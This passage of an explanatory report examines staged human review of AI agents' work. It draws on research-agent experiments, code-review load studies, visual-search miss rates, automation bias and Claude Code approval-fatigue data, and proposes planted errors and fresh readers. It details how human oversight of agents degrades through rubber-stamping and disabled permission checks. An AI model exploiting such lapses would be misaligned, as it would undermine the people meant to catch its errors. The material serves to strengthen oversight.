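Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They took the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and had an agent write its own paper on each. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's "personality" by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when new data has made a particular kind of prediction model unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

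The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1. They found the experiments poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow.

People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable version of each paper. None of these interventions concerned the direction of the research or was a checkpoint in the sense used here. The fix and the extension responded to problems as they arose, and the rewrite came after the agents had drawn their conclusions. A log that recorded only "three human interventions" would make these runs look much more closely supervised than they were.

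In pilot runs, the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers added a gate that required 48 hours of exploration before any writing. But a second agent could waive the requirement if it judged the exploration sufficient. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first had produced some positive results. In the detection run, the agent tried and ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work.

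### Whether earlier review could have caught the faults

The original authors' reviews make it possible to ask when a person could first have noticed each problem. The right-hand column is an inference, since nobody tested these checkpoints:

| Fault in the finished paper | Earliest deliverable likely to show it |
|---|---|
| The agent picked five personality traits by hand, with no principle behind the choice | Assumption list, before the first experiment |
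| It measured traits by counting typical words, which its training text had encouraged | Plan for the measurements |
| It tried a few signals for detecting unreliable predictions and concluded that none could work | Interim findings, at about hour 14 |
| The detector it recommended was close to published methods | Interim findings, when it chose that detector |
| The writing was dense, and both papers ran past the nine-page limit | Draft |

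Both authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, so a reviewer would probably have approved an outline. The problems began when the agents chose data and when early results were disappointing. A reviewer with time for one checkpoint would therefore have done best to wait for the first results. This fits the IDRBench finding that stronger models benefit from feedback after planning as well as during it.

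At that point, an expert could have given the agents knowledge they lacked, much like the fleet manager who knows how long the buses last. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, wrote that he knew from experience that the signals the agent tried don't work. He could have told the agent this on the first day and suggested which published methods to read.

But it isn't clear that the agents would have made good use of the advice. They repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism and received many of the objections that the human experts later raised. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of trying another approach. One reason may be that the AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones. A human reviewer could have told the agent to choose different data and refused to let it continue until it had. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the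 agents also lacked the creativity to find a better approach, which a checkpoint wouldn't fix unless the reviewer came up with one.

Because it relies on hindsight, the table overstates how well real reviews would work. The original authors had spent months on these questions and knew how their own studies had turned out. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. There were only two papers, although a rerun of the detection question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. That agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving only a few hundred dollars for the writing. A reviewer without any expertise would have noticed this at a checkpoint set at half the budget.

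A fairer test would compare the same system with and without human feedback. Agent Laboratory, a 2025 research system that Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, could support such a test because it lets people comment between the literature review, the experiments and the report. *Interaction as Intelligence* reports improvements of 31.8 to 50 percentage points in overall task performance in a user study of another research agent, which people can interrupt as it works. The effect is large, but the study used set tasks and allowed guidance at any time, rather than testing fixed checkpoints in ordinary work.

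### How much work the reviewers can take

Even an excellent reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written code.

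Each reviewer was then handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers reviewed more pull requests than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

Developers didn't reverse more changes or make more fixes after merging. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had caught few serious problems, or perhaps the automated reviewers and tests caught them instead, though a city council has no such tests to rely on. Some faults may also take longer to surface than the study lasted.

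Staging adds to the reviewer's load because each piece of work needs several reviews. Suppose the finance officer has three hours a week for agents' work, and carefully reviewing one briefing's assumptions, cost table and draft takes 90 minutes. The officer can then review two briefings a week. If all six departments from the earlier example send one, an equal split gives each briefing 30 minutes, and the officer will probably skim them all. Giving the bus briefing its full 90 minutes leaves 18 minutes for each of the others. Faster agents don't solve this problem, and departments may make it worse by asking for more briefings when agents can produce them faster.

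### Finding a fair comparison

In the study of 802 developers, those who took up AI tools early had been far more productive than their coworkers before they started, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have credited the tools with that difference. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. By this measure, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and kept rising with use. The researchers don't claim to know the exact size of the effect, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools.

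Records of checkpoints have the same weakness as the comparisons of Registered Reports with ordinary papers. If the city stages only its most important briefings, those briefings may contain more errors than the others simply because they are harder.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI. For those with signs of AI, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review. The lowest rate, under 30%, was among contributors the study calls "fleet operators". Colleagues had reviewed only about half of that group's work even in early 2024,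 before agents were in use.

Looking only at successes can also mislead. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests written by agents and found no visible feedback or corrections from people in 79% of them. This doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary, because the changes merged without visible feedback may have been the easy ones, and a developer may have corrected the agent several times before opening the pull request.

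The city could make the two groups comparable by deciding with a coin toss which briefings get checkpoints. In the earlier four-stage calculation, end-only review left 90% of briefings sound, and three checkpoints followed by a full read left 95% sound. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the city would need about 430 briefings in each group, and few cities will write that many in a decade.

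Because an agent can easily repeat its work, the city could have it write the same briefing twice, once with checkpoints and once without. Ten or twenty such pairs might reveal a large effect from the checkpoints, though not a small one, because both versions in a pair would cover the same topic. Someone who took no part in the reviews should read both versions without knowing which is which and list the serious faults in each. The fleet manager shouldn't do this, because they have already corrected the service life in one version.

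## How closely people review when asked repeatedly

The most serious objection to staging is that careful reviewers start to skim when they are asked to review repeatedly. In the four-stage calculation, careful reviews raised the share of sound briefings from 66% to 89%, while skimming raised it only to 72%.

The argument is that the transport director has limited attention, so each of four checkpoints gets less of it than a single checkpoint would. Most deliverables are sound, so nearly every review ends in approval, and after a while the director approves out of habit. When a faulty deliverable gets through, it has the director's approval, so later readers are less inclined to question it. If this is right, the city would do better with one careful review at the end.

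The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Much of it comes from studies in which people search images for tumours, weapons or manufacturing faults, and the researchers know what there is to find.

### When most of the work is sound

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. They also decided more quickly that there was nothing to find when tools were rare.

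The same thing seems to happen to specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. With these added, about one case in a hundred showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the second session was a study, but that should have made them less careful, if anything, because no patient was waiting for the result.

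*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other things about as well when targets were rare as when they weren't, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting a rare one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The fleet manager might likewise see "12 years", find it slightly odd, and let it pass because the agent's figures are usually right.

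If one assumption list in ten contains a serious error and each list has 30 lines, only one line in 300 has a serious error, which is close to the rate of cancer in ordinary breast screening. Any particular kind of error is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

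Experiments differ on whether people miss rare targets more often, and why. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of these misses are slips by people who answer too quickly, and that people catch them if they can correct their last answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses to drifting attention. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval would help with slips, but not with drifting attention.

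The city still ends up with fewer faults when its agent is more reliable, even though people catch a smaller share of them. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people would miss 35 tools in 1,000 displays that contained 500, and three in 1,000 displays that contained ten. But reviewing achieves much less, because people would look through the same number of displays to find seven tools instead of 465.

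Errors in a briefing are probably harder to find than a tool in a picture, because someone looking for a tool knows what it looks like, whereas the fleet manager doesn't know in advance that the error will be in the service life. On the other hand, the fleet manager has known for years how long the buses last, so a wrong number may be more obvious to them than a faint shadow on an X-ray is to a radiologist.

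### Checking after somebody else

Staged review often has several people check the same work in turn. If each independently caught 70% of errors, two would catch 91% and three would catch 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives these figures but explains that real teams may catch fewer errors, because people may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking the same thing. Psychologists call this social loafing.

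Cymek ran two experiments in which people inspected images for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with the second person inspecting the images after the first. When the second person couldn't see what the first had marked, there was no sign of loafing. When the second person could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time. They found about as many targets as the first person and raised fewer false alarms, though they had the first person's marks to help them. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

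In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people checked a document for errors, which is closer to the bus briefing. The second checker spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. This fairly directly supports the claim that people are less likely to question an error once someone has approved it. Hospital staff who double-check drug doses have also told interviewers that the second check can weaken individual responsibility and that people may defer to authority.

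Expecting a later check may do less harm. In a simulated search for flaws in copper parts, which Cymek also summarizes, first inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone. So knowing that the director will read the draft won't necessarily make the fleet manager skim the assumption list.

When the first checker is a machine, automation bias is also a risk. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes this bias as over-trusting an automated system that has been reliable in the past. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's first 72 marks were all correct,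 but in the last part of the experiment it missed five defects. The students who checked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, time spent on a review is a poor measure of how closely someone reads.

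These results allow a rough estimate of the worst case, in which an early checkpoint does more harm than good. Suppose the director catches 70% of errors in a draft that nobody has reviewed, so 30% get through. Then the city adds an earlier checkpoint, where the fleet manager skims the draft and catches 20%. If the fleet manager's approval lowers the director's catch rate in the same proportion as the robot lowered the students', the director catches only 55% of the remaining errors. In total, 36% of errors get through, up from 30% without the extra checkpoint.

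If the fleet manager reads carefully and catches 70% of errors, only 13.5% get through. Even if the director then stopped reading, the result would be no worse than with the director alone. The estimate of how much attention drops comes from students inspecting circuit boards, so 36% is only an illustration. But an early review that nobody has time to do properly may be worse than no early review.

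### What users do with permission prompts

The best field data on repeated approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It normally asked users to approve each command or file change, until Anthropic switched most individual and team plans to automatic checks in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

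Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

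The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic's account also doesn't establish that the dangerous command came at a random point for each tester, which makes the drop over time weaker evidence of fatigue. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic checks. Even so, 17% is low for an obvious danger at the start of a session, before testers had much time to get tired.

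According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This seems to become more common with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for about 750 sessions.

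But the experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. That is plausible, since people who no longer approve each action can still watch and step in when something looks wrong. But users who reach 750 sessions may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only mean that people had found the setting they wanted.

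### What an approval rate can show

If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading. The experiment with testers is much better evidence, because the researchers knew that the command was dangerous.

The city will have the same difficulty with its own records. Suppose one deliverable in ten has a serious error, and reviewers never send back sound work:

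| Reviewer | Errors caught | Work approved | Chance of approving 40 deliverables in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Careful | 70% | 93% | 5% |
| Shallow | 20% | 98% | 45% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The city would need ten briefings to accumulate forty reviews, which might take a year or more. Forty approvals in a row would be a warning, but two rejections would be weak evidence either way, because a careful or a shallow reviewer could easily produce them. Rejections also don't prove that a reviewer is careful. A director who sent back 7% of deliverables at random would have the same approval rate as the careful reviewer but catch only 7% of the errors.

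Permission requests are also a poor stand-in for outlines and drafts. They can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, while the bus briefing has four checkpoints over a couple of weeks. For each request, a user can often tell at a glance whether the action is safe, whereas the director has to decide whether 20 pages make a sound case.

Claude Code users seem to treat plans differently from individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. But not every rejection means the user found a fault, because a plan has many acceptable versions and some users must have wanted a different one or thought of something to add. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many approved plans had faults. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment, people trusted flawed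 plans nearly as often as sound ones.

### After the outline has been approved

An approval can also affect the reviewer's later judgement through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, even an arbitrary one. Suppose the fleet manager isn't sure how long the buses last. If the agent asks whether 12 years is right, they might say "maybe a bit longer" and change it to 13, at which point electric and diesel cost exactly the same. They might have said 15 if the agent had asked for their figure before showing its own.

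An approved outline could have the same effect on a whole argument, for instance by making the director treat leasing as a digression. None of the inspection experiments tested this, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess. The closest evidence is that Cymek's second inspectors searched for less time when they could see the first person's marks.

Reopening a decision is also socially awkward, which is partly why companies keep funding failing projects. If the finance office questions the service life in the last week, the fleet manager has to admit missing it, and the director may have to tell the council that the briefing will be late. After three people have approved the table, each can also reasonably assume that one of the others checked the 12-year figure.

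### Fewer checkpoints and better questions

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale and warns that reviewers are prone to alert fatigue and automation bias. It recommends requiring approval at significant points, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It also recommends that requests be short and make the risk clear, and that reviewers know the subject.

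The city could follow this advice by stopping the agent for review of the assumptions that could reverse the ranking, and again before the draft goes to the council. The outline could go to the director with the assumptions, without a separate review.

This would also make errors more common among the lines people read. Perhaps four of the 30 lines in the assumption list could change the recommendation. If the serious error in every tenth list is always in one of those four, then one in 40 of the lines reviewers read would be wrong, instead of one in 300. As with the checkpoint packet, the agent chooses what to highlight, so the reviewer still needs access to the full list.

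IMDA suggests having people edit something as complex as a plan before the agent goes ahead, and requiring a written justification for high-risk actions, both of which take more than a click. But He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that editing a plan didn't make people better at judging it, so the wording of the question probably matters more than the chance to edit.

Research on visual search suggests that the wording of a review question may affect how often people miss rare problems. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was there. People no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones. In a follow-up by other researchers, people first picked the most similar item and then decided whether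 it was a target. The extra misses returned at that second step.

Becker and colleagues consider the first version impractical for an airport, because somebody would have to investigate an item in every bag. It is more practical for a briefing, where looking up one figure takes a few minutes. The agent could ask the fleet manager which of the four figures is most likely to be wrong, and the fleet manager would look that one up in the city's own records, whether or not it seemed wrong. This also avoids the yes-or-no judgement that brought the misses back. Nobody has shown that the method works for documents, but it is easy to try.

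The agent can also ask for the fleet manager's own figure before showing the one it found, to reduce anchoring. If the two figures differ, say 15 and 12, they can discuss the difference.

### How to tell whether reviewers are reading

IMDA also advises organisations to audit their reviewers. A low rate of rejecting or changing the agent's work may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. Both are worth recording, but neither is enough to judge a reviewer by, because a good agent also leads to few rejections, and Cymek and colleagues' students missed defects without visibly hurrying. The framework's closest example to the bus briefing is a PwC Singapore system that drafts sections of internal reports. Staff must treat the text as a first draft and check its accuracy and completeness, but the example includes no figures on how many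 errors they find.

Planting errors directly measures how often reviewers catch them. Airports already do this by projecting images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners are alerted immediately when they have spotted a planted item, and in the United States, those who fall below a standard must take extra training.

Planting can also improve detection. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays in which Ts were much more common and showed the students the right answer after each. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with few false alarms. They also took slightly longer to decide that there was no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

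Later experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that this worked mainly because people came to expect more targets, rather than because they received feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a larger drop in people's willingness to report rare targets, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. The city should therefore tell reviewers about the planted errors they missed, but it needn't give them feedback each time they approve a sound list.

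But when students looked for both Ts and Os, planting letters mainly helped them find whichever one the researchers had planted more often. If the city plants only wrong numbers, the director may get better at finding them and still not notice that the night routes are missing. The city should sometimes remove a section or weaken a piece of evidence instead.

Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier experiments, bursts of frequent targets raised false alarms as well as detection.

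Measuring how closely people review takes far fewer reviews with planted errors than with approval rates. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 88%. If they find four, it is probably between 6% and 44%. The city can also use the catch rate to allow for missed errors when it estimates how often the agent makes mistakes. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which the city should try to ensure by copying mistakes the agent has made.

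Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, or the first one they find may destroy their trust in the process. The city also has to keep the planted version away from the agent and reveal the error as soon as the review ends. Otherwise, a test could put a false 12 into the council's briefing.

### A fresh reader and the right to reopen

Someone who took no part in the earlier reviews should read the whole draft. In Cymek's experiments, people who couldn't see the previous inspector's marks didn't search less. This reader should therefore start without the list of approvals, using only the draft and the council's original request.

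A fresh reader will raise some false alarms. They may ask why the briefing uses 15 years when the federal website gives 12, a question the fleet manager settled weeks ago. If they write down their objections before seeing the record of earlier decisions, they can then cross out the ones with good answers. A second reader also may not help. Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether having two people search reduces the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and Cymek notes that some mammography studies found little or no advantage over one reader. A second full reading may not be worth the hours for most of the city's briefings, but it probably is for one about replacing a bus fleet.

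The reader's objections will achieve little if nobody can reopen an approved stage. The city could decide in advance that the fresh reader and anyone responsible for an assumption may reopen a stage by giving a reason, without the original reviewer's permission. Some approvals can also expire automatically. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's examples, requires new approval to edit files in each session.

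It would also help to record what each approval was for. Currently, "checked against the retirement records" and "read it, no objections" both produce the same tick beside the service life. In the document-checking experiment, people checked less carefully only after a highly reliable colleague, so a note that nobody had compared the figure with the records might keep the next reader alert. The fleet manager could also reopen the figure more easily, because nobody would have claimed to have checked it.
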